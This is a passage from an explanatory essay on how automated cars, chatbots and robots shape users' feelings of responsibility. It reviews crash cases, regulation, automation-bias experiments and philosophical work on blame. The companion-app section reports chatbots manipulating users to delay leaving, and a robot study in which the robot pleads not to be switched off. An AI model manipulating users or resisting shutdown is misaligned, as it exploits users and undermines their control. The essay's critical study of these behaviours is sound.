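Contrary to the researchers' prediction, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control. Under shared control, they were also associated with feeling more responsible. This second result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the many relationships tested, and the participants all came from one university community. But neither result supports the assumption that drivers who feel responsible or in control will react sooner.

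Shared control did seem to help drivers avoid the motorcyclist. They reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin than under traded control. The difference in reaction time is less certain, because the researchers defined a reaction differently in the two modes but measured the safety margin in the same way. Erhardsson and Lidander suggest a similar design for level 2, in which the car adjusts the steering only while the driver is steering. Drivers would then keep doing the task they are responsible for, and would need fewer reminders of that responsibility.

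### Signals that contradict each other

The name of a driver-assistance system may give the first wrong impression. Volvo's Pilot Assist, Nissan's ProPilot and Tesla's Autopilot are all level 2 systems, and a buyer could reasonably wonder whether the "pilot" is the person or the car. The steering may then suggest that it is the car. Novakazi and colleagues report that some of Volvo's participants felt they were competing with the car for control, and that this made them feel they could disengage.

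Hands-on-wheel alerts are meant to correct this impression, but drivers may instead learn to touch the wheel when they hear a chime rather than to watch the road. In Volvo's level 2 mode, letting go of the wheel triggered a visual and audible warning, and the system switched itself off if the driver ignored it for ten seconds. Many participants didn't notice the icon until they heard the sound. Erhardsson and Lidander argue that drivers may conclude that letting go is acceptable when a car lets them do it for 15 seconds without consequence.

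A camera that monitors the driver's eyes comes closer to checking the driver's real duty, which is to pay attention, but it can't detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Drivers may also come to rely on the camera to catch their lapses, much as they rely on the automated steering.

Handover warnings can cause a more dangerous confusion. Three of Volvo's participants felt less responsible at level 4 because the system alerted them when they were needed. That was sensible, since the mode was designed to give a minute's notice. But a level 2 system may fail without warning, as George and colleagues' simulator did. In a car with both modes, a driver who learns to rely on warnings at level 4 may also rely on them at level 2, where doing so could be fatal.

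### The operator in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) recounts that the software misidentified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a cyclist, which delayed the braking. The safety operator behind the wheel did not notice her until a second before the crash. Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

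The operator's job was to watch the road, and US crash investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, so it would have been a mistake for the operator to feel no responsibility. But the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when people watch a system that usually works. Someone who deserves part of the blame can still be a moral crumple zone if they also take the blame that belongs to others.

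People tend to blame the human when an automated car crashes. Zhai and colleagues cite research which found that people held the operator more responsible than Uber for the Tempe crash. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged imaginary crashes. When a human and an automated system shared control and both failed to brake, people were more likely to blame the human, regardless of which was the main driver. But when the secondary driver wrongly took over and caused a crash, they blamed the secondary driver, even if it was a machine.

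### Passengers without a steering wheel

Zhai and colleagues tested whether people hold a passenger responsible for a crash when the car has no steering wheel or other controls, so the passenger cannot drive it. They ran seven experiments with 2,668 people in China and South Korea. Participants read about a car that hit and injured a pedestrian who suddenly crossed the road. The person in the car was the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

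In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the car's owner or passenger and another party, such as the manufacturer or the taxi driver. They gave more points to users of driverless cars than to ordinary taxi passengers. Across five similar experiments, the difference was 1.07 standard deviations for owners and 0.67 for driverless taxi passengers, which is fairly large for a psychological experiment.

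The fixed total does not explain this result, because the pattern was the same in another experiment where participants rated the person in the car on a separate scale. The pattern also held when participants imagined *themselves* in the car. That finding bears most directly on users' own sense of responsibility, although the participants only imagined the crash.

Participants gave all three kinds of passenger, including those in driverless cars, similar ratings for control over the driving. *Human and machine drivers*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found that people hold a human less responsible as automation increases, partly because the human seems to have less control. Perceived control may therefore explain why passengers get less blame than drivers, but not why one kind of passenger gets more blame than another.

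Zhai and colleagues propose that people expect users of driverless cars to foresee the possible consequences. Participants agreed more strongly that these users should have anticipated such an accident. In a statistical analysis, these expectations accounted for about 40% of the difference between the owner and the ordinary taxi passenger, and about 45% of the difference between the two kinds of taxi passenger.

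One of their own experiments suggests that foreseeability is not the whole explanation. When the crash happened while the customer was still waiting to be picked up, participants held the driverless taxi customer no more responsible than the ordinary one. Both customers had chosen their kind of taxi, and the risks of driverless cars were just as foreseeable from the pavement. Being inside the car therefore seems to matter too. (Owners still received more responsibility than either customer, even when they were not in the car.)

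A passenger's knowledge that a driverless car might crash is also a poor reason to blame them if it does. A passenger in an ordinary taxi knows that human drivers make mistakes, and neither passenger can prevent a crash. The driverless taxi passenger would be more responsible only if they had reason to think the service was unusually dangerous. An owner's position is different because they may have neglected a repair or ignored a recall.

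Owners may be legally responsible anyway. Zhai and colleagues describe a regulation in Shenzhen, China, under which the owner or user of a car with nobody in the driver's seat must compensate the victim of a crash. If a defect caused the crash, the owner or user can then claim the money from the manufacturer or seller. Such a rule helps victims get paid quickly, but an owner could easily mistake the duty to pay for a finding of fault.

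### Misleading names and the rules on drivers' roles

Regulators have begun to treat the wording of advertisements as a safety matter. In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The DMV's statement, published in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, also cites Tesla's claim that its system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not operate autonomously.

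An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to avoid the dealer suspension. In February 2026, the DMV ruled that Tesla had complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026). The company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

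"Supervised" at least tells drivers they have a job. But the DMV ruled only on whether the wording was misleading, not on how responsible drivers felt, and a new name doesn't change how the car behaves. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink points out that manufacturers say the driver is responsible at all times, although their designs affect how likely the driver is to intervene. The article describes the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2019, ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot.

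In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $240 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. A driver's responsibility therefore does not always protect the manufacturer. In October 2026, however, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had deceived them into believing that its cars could fully drive themselves. The court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling did not decide whether the statement was true, but it shows that drivers' beliefs can be hard to trace to advertising, since customers may have seen different advertisements or none.

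International rules cover both how these systems are designed and how they are described to customers. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, applies to "driver control assistance systems", which include level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible, the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give warnings if not, and manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do. UN Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane and warn the driver before handing back control. More than 50 countries and other parties apply it, and a 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed it allows to 130 km/h. Some manufacturers have recently paused their level 3 systems, citing high costs and weak demand. The United States does not apply these UN regulations, which is one reason a state regulator ruled on the words Tesla used for its systems.

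The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines drivers' responsibility more clearly. If an approved car is driving itself but may need to hand back control, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". That person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but must stay fit to drive and respond to a "transition demand", an alert to take over. They become responsible for the driving again when they take control or when the time allowed for the handover runs out. A company is responsible for how the car drives itself. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

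This division matches duties to control much better than telling drivers they are always responsible. It works only if drivers know which mode the car is in and can understand the traffic quickly enough after an alert. The government commissioned research on the second problem, the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). The Act became law in May 2024, but most of its system depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027. Under that plan, British drivers in 2026 still cannot rely on the user-in-charge immunity, however capable their cars seem.

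## Can a design make users feel responsible for the machine's own welfare?

People can feel that they owe a machine something, such as staying to talk to it, sparing its feelings or leaving it switched on. A human-like appearance can lead users to shift responsibility for an outcome onto a machine, but it can also make them feel responsible for looking after the machine.

Users' sense of responsibility for a machine's welfare is correct only if the machine has *moral status*, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, contrast a cat with a car. People have a duty to the cat itself to treat it well, but any duty to treat a car well is a duty to its owner. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could have moral status, but a design can make people treat a system as if it has moral status whether or not it does.

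*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this "false sense of responsibility", which can include guilt at failing to meet a system's supposed needs. One of its sources, *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022), analyses 582 posts about mental health by users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some users felt that Replika had needs and emotions that they had to attend to, and occasionally they put those needs before their own. The users chose to post about their experiences, so the posts show that this happens but not how often.

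A user's sense of duty to a machine can conflict with their real duty to a person. Suppose the insurer's system answered every rejected recommendation with "I worked so hard on this one." If an assessor approved an unjustified refusal of a claim because they felt sorry for the system, they would wrong the claimant to protect feelings the system probably doesn't have.

### Robots that people had to switch off

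*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a plea could make people leave a robot on. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled what the robot said. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off. For about half of them, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

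Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Others had reasons unrelated to its welfare, such as being afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Some of the 30 people who switched it off despite the plea may also have felt guilty about it. The experiment shows that a plea changes what people do, but the share who left the robot on (30%) does not measure how many felt a duty to it.

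The researchers also varied how personal the conversation was. With half the participants, the robot joked, mentioned its coming birthday and referred back to earlier topics, while with the others it kept to the task. This made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards. Participants hesitated longest, for 14 seconds on average, when the task-focused robot suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with people's impression of the robot and took time to make sense of, so a long hesitation need not be a sign of guilt.

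Ten minutes is too short to show the effects of a long shared history. Freire and colleagues say that seeming to know and remember the user is one of the chatbot features that may encourage attachment, but they cite a conceptual analysis for this, not an experiment.

People can see a machine as dying even if it never speaks. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm leaned towards them and nodded as if interested. A researcher then asked them to press the arm's power switch to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in robots, and 17 of the 20 described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself first, and 17 of the 20 described this neutrally, for example as going to sleep.

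Students who saw the gentler shutdown also rated the arm as more alive (3.1 out of 5, against 2.7). A design that makes switching off a machine feel less like killing it may therefore make the machine seem more alive. Oberlender and Erel did not ask whether the students felt responsible, and a student could find the collapse sad without feeling guilty about it.

Most people don't seem to think they owe machines much when they consider the question calmly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including animals and objects. On average, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They also rated how far each thing could be treated rightly or wrongly, and every AI system scored below an ant. But participants were judging pictures and short descriptions,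 and none of the systems was pleading with them. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 design features in which displays of emotion were among the strongest predictors of moral concern.

### Companion apps that make it hard to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and did so more often in longer conversations.

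They then examined how six popular apps replied to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said it was leaving. The researchers classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would be hurt or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave none. These were short conversations with a simulated user in 2025, and long-standing users may get different replies.

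To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Type of reply | Example of its wording | Average further messages | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
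| Need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Something left to say | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and De Freitas and colleagues reported that the most effective led to up to 14 times more messages. But the reply that appealed most directly to a sense of duty had the smallest effect. Participants' ratings of their curiosity and anger statistically accounted for some of the extra messages, while their ratings of guilt and expected enjoyment did not. The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay someone's departure, but gives little evidence that it does so by making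 them feel responsible for the chatbot.

The study does contain signs of a sense of obligation milder than guilt. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. Of those who had received the plea of need, 54% answered politely. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The guilt questions covered remorse and wanting to apologise, so they could easily miss people who only felt it would be rude to leave without a word.

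Guilt might also need a closer relationship than 15 minutes can produce, as De Freitas and colleagues expected. In a further experiment, they found that manipulation worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but they tested only the promise of "one more thing", which works through curiosity. We don't yet know whether a chatbot's plea that it needs the user would be more powerful after a year of conversations.

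Companies have some reason to avoid the crudest appeals. When 1,137 other people each read one of these replies from an imaginary app, the reply pleading that the app needed them raised their intention to stop using it from 46 to 70 out of 100. The reply promising one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not raise that intention.

Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can do without this kind of manipulation. Freire and colleagues conclude from this that the manipulation is a design choice, but the record doesn't show that the other companies chose it deliberately. A model might pick up clinginess from its training, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises.

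### Emotions that fit the machine

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose an *Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, under which an AI system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its real capacities and moral status. Schwitzgebel first suggested the idea with Mara Garza in the 2015 paper *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*.

Users *overshoot* when they react as if a system had more capacity for welfare, or a higher moral status, than it has. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's example is a parent who feels inclined to spend money their child needs for emergency dental care on luxury features for a chatbot. Users can also overshoot with a machine that has feelings. If an AI had a mouse's interests but behaved like a person, users would be right to care about it but wrong to think it needed what a person needs.

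Users *undershoot* when they react as if a system had less capacity for welfare or a lower moral status than it has. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI with all the interests of an adult human, housed in a bland box that can only display text. It wants to live, but the user sees only a warning that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, followed by "Continue? Y/N". Even a user who knew that the box was a person might press Y for a trivial reason.

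Users can also care about a machine to the right degree but be wrong about what is good for it. A company might build assistants that want rest but train them to express delight at working 168 hours a week. Users could care a great deal about these assistants and still overwork them.

The policy allows for fiction, so a player may cry over a game character, provided that their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. But designers also need other rules. If players wrongly believed that the characters they shot were suffering, a studio could satisfy the policy by creating characters that really suffered, which would be far worse than the players' mistake.

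### When a machine's moral status is unknown

To apply the policy, a designer has to know a system's moral status, but experts disagree about both the facts and the values involved. They dispute, for example, whether a system needs a body to feel anything, and whether a system that pursues goals but feels nothing could matter morally.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo argue that a system's design should reflect the uncertainty about whether it matters morally. A chatbot could respond to questions about its feelings by explaining why experts are unsure. Systems that are more likely to matter could have more features that arouse empathy, such as faces and voices. The aim is for users to be appropriately unsure whether a system matters, not confident that it matters a little. A one-in-twenty chance that a system suffers as much as a person is different from a certainty that it suffers a twentieth as much.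 Similarly, someone who hears scratching behind a wall and thinks it is probably a pipe but possibly a trapped cat has a reason to go and look.

It is doubtful whether an interface can produce this state of mind. A pained face doesn't show how likely the machine is to be sentient, and people may feel sympathy for it even if they believe a label that says "I am not sentient". Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that people's emotions can conflict with their beliefs in this way.

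Designers might also deliberately make a system seem to deserve more or less concern than it does. If users tend to see a type of chatbot as more human than it is, making it less human-like corrects their error. Making users care less than they should, on the grounds that caring would be dangerous, is harder to justify because it is arguably deception. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave open whether it is ever warranted.

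Schwitzgebel also proposes a way to avoid the problem altogether. His "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", quoted in *AI systems must not confuse users*, advises against creating systems whose moral standing is unclear. But developers would have to agree on which systems those are, and some people already believe current language models are sentient while others are sure no AI ever could be.

### Exploiting concern and suppressing it

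If companion chatbots have no welfare, users who look after them bear a burden that benefits only the company. Monti (2026) argues that Replika risks dehumanising its users because it invites or demands emotional engagement that it cannot return. Users who learn to ignore a chatbot's pleas may be harmed too. Schwitzgebel and Sebo cite Kate Darling's suggestion that habitual callousness towards lifelike machines might spread to people and animals, though they note that this needs testing. If it does spread, that would be a reason to remove the pleas rather than train users to resist them.

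If a system did have welfare, removing every sign of feeling would be a serious wrong, because its users could harm it without noticing. Companies have an incentive to make a system seem needier to profit from users' attachment, or more like a tool to avoid regulation. A system's pleas or cheerful denials are therefore weak evidence of whether it can suffer.

The case against clingy goodbyes doesn't depend on whether chatbots have welfare. A friend has moral status, but is still being manipulative if they say "I exist solely for you" or grab someone's arm to stop them leaving. Even if a companion chatbot had welfare, its users would not have to stay whenever it asked.

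If a chatbot could suffer, the company that runs it would have more control over its welfare than its users would. A user can be kind to the chatbot and can close the app, but usually can't find out whether closing it does any harm. The company decides how the chatbot is trained, what it says when someone leaves and whether it keeps running. A user who worried about logging off would therefore be feeling a responsibility that belonged mostly to the company.

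## Is it right to make people feel responsible for what they could not control?

A designer may want users to feel more responsible than they are. Suppose the insurer shows its assessors a message before each refusal: "You are personally responsible for what happens to this family." The assessor still has 2 minutes and 24 seconds per claim, so the message is false for most claims. The insurer could defend the message by arguing that it makes assessors careful, that decent people feel some responsibility even for harm that wasn't their fault, or that someone has to answer to the family.

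### Does it make people more careful?

People who have an automated aid often stop checking for themselves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who did a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the gauges were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the gauges or the map contradicted the aid's instruction, and students obeyed the aid 3.9 times on average. Only one student never did. (Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, because it was usually right.)

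Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people show less automation bias when they are accountable, meaning that they expect to have to justify themselves to someone. Participants showed less bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference.

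These experiments changed what participants would have to do afterwards, but that may not have changed how responsible they felt. A clerk who knows an audit is coming can prepare excuses without feeling responsible, and someone can feel deeply responsible for work that nobody will ever ask about.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also linked perceived accountability to less automation bias.

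The pilots' result is the best evidence that feeling accountable itself matters, but it is only a correlation found after the fact. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable would change nothing. The researchers' instructions may have failed because professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do, whereas students in a laboratory normally don't.

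### Stakes and warnings with today's AI

Experiments with AI advice give less reason for optimism. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) examines what happens when people receive wrong advice and can decline to answer. In one of its experiments, with 843 people, some participants had money riding on their accuracy. The AI's effect on their answers was as follows:

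| Effect of having AI advice | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Down 17 percentage points | Down 11 percentage points |
| "I don't know" answers | Down 30 percentage points | Down 33 percentage points |

The money therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. It made people with AI advice slightly more willing to say "I don't know", but it affected people without the advice at least as much, so the gap between the two groups did not close.

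Participants had a financial stake but did not have to explain their answers to anyone, so the experiment did not test accountability. It does show that giving people a reason to care may not be enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to the advice raised people's confidence from 30% to 76% while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. A confident person has little reason to check, however responsible they feel. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes related experiments in which people who trusted technology more were more likely to follow faulty advice, and people who enjoy thinking hard were better at rejecting it.

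Telling people what can go wrong may work better than telling them they are responsible. In an experiment with an AI dashboard that supported decisions, people told about the system's errors checked more thoroughly, but people told about their own responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports that a general warning about an AI's mistakes made people less likely to adopt its bias.

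*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports on interviews with people who use generative AI in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They checked AI output especially when someone outside the business would hold them to account for it, which suggests that accountability does prompt checking at work. One interviewee, who led research and development in printing and design, let AI help with analysis but said that "the financial decisions... still remain with me." That sense of responsibility was accurate, because this person did make the decisions. Others wanted to check claims but couldn't, because the tools did not reliably supply sources, and holding these users more accountable would not have changed that.

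*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial due to run until December 2027, should provide more direct evidence. Participants forecast demand for a product, some with an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

### What exaggeration adds

Even if accountability worked every time, that would not justify exaggerating it, because the experiments compare people who are accountable with people who are not. To support the insurer's message, an experiment would have to compare people who feel responsible for exactly what they control with people who feel responsible for more, and none of these experiments did. Titah also found that a stronger sense of agency had no significant influence on whether drivers intended to retake control.

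Exaggerating people's responsibility could make some work worse. Suppose 10 of the assessor's 200 recommendations are wrong, and 8 of those are among 40 claims that look odd in the summary. An assessor who reads those 40 files properly will catch 8 errors. One who feels equally responsible for every family may spend 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each of the 200 files, a fifth of the time needed. If that catches a fifth of the errors, the assessor will find only 2.

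The cheese factory is a more realistic example because its costs are known. The control-room operator's memory is wrong about 10% of the time, so the operator will doubt about 14 of the 144 alerts a day. If guilt about ruined milk led the operator to inspect the tank each time, the inspections would cost about 10,800 shekels a day and prevent expected losses of about 160 shekels. In a nuclear power station, where a missed fault can be catastrophic, the same caution might be worth the money. But a designer could then truthfully tell the operators that the stakes are high and give them time to inspect.

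### The lorry driver's regret

Another reason to want people to feel responsible, besides encouraging care, is that a person who has caused a death may owe the dead something even if no amount of care could have prevented it. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver to argue that people can be answerable without being at fault. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Williams himself was interested in what the driver feels.

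Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears of the death may wish it had not happened, but the driver regrets that he was the one who caused it, and he usually wants to make amends. He can feel this without believing he should have driven differently. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would find something wrong with a driver who agreed at once and carried on as normal.

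Under the *control principle*, people are not morally responsible for what they could not control. Agent-regret conflicts with this principle only if the regret amounts to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates the principle with a careful driver whose car unexpectedly loses a wheel. She is blameless for the damage, but she may still reasonably feel that she is connected to it in a way that the other people on the road are not.

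The insurance assessor who refused a valid claim because a software update had swapped two dates is in a similar position. It would be fitting for the assessor to feel this kind of regret about the refusal, and perhaps to write to the family. The assessor could do neither if the insurer hid the outcome, so there is a case for designs that let people learn what they have caused.

That argument doesn't extend to designs that intensify the feeling. In Williams's example, the driver feels terrible and other people try to console him, and both responses are appropriate. A message that reads "You ruined this family" does the opposite of consoling the assessor. The insurer's original message also comes before any harm has happened, so there is nothing yet to regret.

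Williams also says that a spectator beside the driver in the cab would feel differently from him, unless the spectator thought they might have prevented the accident. A designer of automated cars can make a passenger think this by installing an emergency button that does nothing. After an accident, the passenger would feel the driver's kind of regret because the designer had deceived them about what they could have done.

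### Moral entanglement

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) uses everyday cases to explain why people should sometimes take responsibility for what someone or something else did. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents are not to blame, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what being a parent involves.

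Goetze calls the parents' connection to what the child did *moral entanglement*. People are morally entangled with someone else's behaviour when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other person's begins. The parents shaped the child, but the child acted independently. Goetze regards the lorry driver as entangled with his own past self, because it is unclear what he might have done differently, although he had no reason at the time to act differently.

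Entanglement gives a person reasons to take on some of the duties of someone at fault, such as apologising, explaining, making amends and feeling bad. These reasons are stronger when the connection is more important to the person's identity, so a parent usually has more reason to answer for a child than a citizen has to answer for a country. Goetze thinks strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones create only reasons that other considerations can outweigh.

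Goetze applies this mainly to computing professionals. They choose the training data, decide what behaviour to reward and judge when a system is ready, so their agency is entangled with the system's behaviour even if they could not have predicted a particular harm. They are also often in the best position to fix it. People who deploy the system are entangled with it too, because they determine the situations in which it operates.

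On this account, the insurer's developer and manager have more to answer for than the assessor, who did not train the system or choose to use it. The theory therefore supports a message to the developer better than the message to the assessor. The developer could also act on such a message, for example by correcting the records and checking whether other claims were affected.

However, if responsibility depends on identity, an assessor who has made the job the centre of their life would have stronger reasons to take responsibility than a developer who sees programming as a way to pay the rent. A company could even increase its employees' obligations by encouraging them to identify with their work. It seems better to give more weight to how far someone shaped the system and what they can now do to repair the harm.

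### Expecting guilt and thinking it deserved

Even if many people feel guilty after accidents they could not control, it does not follow that they should. *Guilt Without Fault* (Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga, 2022) reports three studies of such guilt in accidents involving conventional and automated cars. In the first, people's judgements of responsibility were more closely associated with guilt than with sadness, remorse or anger.

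In the other two studies, participants generally accepted the control principle and said that people riding in an automated car should not feel guilty about an accident, yet they attributed guilt to these riders. The two responses may be consistent, because participants may have expected the riders to feel guilty without thinking the guilt was deserved, just as someone can expect a friend to be frightened on a perfectly safe roller coaster.

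Participants' judgements about the law are harder to defend. In the third study, they considered passengers in automated cars more legally liable than the passengers, or even the drivers, of conventional cars. The effect was especially strong when the researchers prompted them to think about the passenger's guilt.

This finding suggests that making people feel guilty could do harm beyond the discomfort. If observers treat guilt as a sign of liability, then a design that makes a passenger feel guilty may also make other people more willing to hold that passenger liable. Their judgment would then seem to confirm the passenger's guilt, even though the guilt had influenced it. The participants judged imaginary accidents, so it is not yet known whether a real jury would make the same mistake.

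### Choosing to answer for a machine

People sometimes accept responsibility that nobody could fairly impose on them. The owner of a small restaurant might pay for a customer's ruined coat although the waiter slipped on something another customer had spilled. Conradie and Nagel (2025), in *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies*, make a case for taking responsibility where the outcome comes from an autonomous machine. An argument for this needs at least four premises:

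1. Autonomous machines sometimes cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.
2. It is bad if nobody answers for that harm.
3. A person can come to have a duty to answer for it by choosing to do so.
4. Some people have good reasons to make that choice.

If all four premises are true, those people have good reason to take responsibility, and doing so would fill at least part of the gap. Kiener would reject the first premise if "responsible" means answerable, since he thinks many people already are. Lauwaert and Oimann challenge the second in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, arguing that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Whether a gap is a problem may depend on what is missing. A victim who has received compensation, an explanation and an apology might not need anyone to blame, but one who has received none of them has good reason to want someone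 to come forward.

The third premise is plausible because people create duties for themselves all the time, for example by making promises. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes *being* responsible for a future task or outcome from *taking* responsibility for it, and argues that people can take responsibility for things still beyond their control. It also asks whether they can take on too much. A nurse who promises that no patient on the ward will ever be harmed has taken on something impossible, and may neglect the patients who can be helped.

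A choice also can't change the past. If the restaurant owner says "I take responsibility", that can create a duty to pay, but it can't make the owner the person who spilled the water. Champagne and Tonkens make a more demanding proposal, that a military commander should agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. A person can accept punishment, but it is doubtful that they can become *blameworthy* for a future accident just by volunteering.

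The fourth premise needs a reason that singles out particular people. One possible reason is Goetze's moral entanglement, which applies to those who built or deployed the machine. Others are having profited from the machine and having the power to prevent the next accident. All three apply more strongly to the insurer's manager than to the assessor.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not support a design that makes users feel responsible without their choosing to. The restaurant owner's act has moral force because the owner chose it. A charity that took money from a donor's account without permission could not defend itself by saying that giving the same money would have been generous. The insurer's message similarly puts the burden of having taken responsibility on someone who never took it.

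The insurer could instead ask assessors to volunteer to contact families after a wrongful refusal, giving them the time and authority to reopen claims and not penalizing anyone who declined. Those who accepted would have a real duty, so their sense of responsibility would be accurate. If assessors feared losing their jobs for declining, the offer would be little better than a pseudo-choice, and those who accepted out of fear would be complying with the insurer rather than taking responsibility.

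### Guilt that nobody deserves

An exaggerated sense of responsibility can be unfair to the person who has it. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* makes a related point about punishing drivers for accidents that people typically can't prevent. It cites the legal theorists von Hirsch and Simester, who argue that when the state condemns someone, the condemnation must be true, partly because people who have done nothing wrong have a right not to be labeled wrongdoers by the state.

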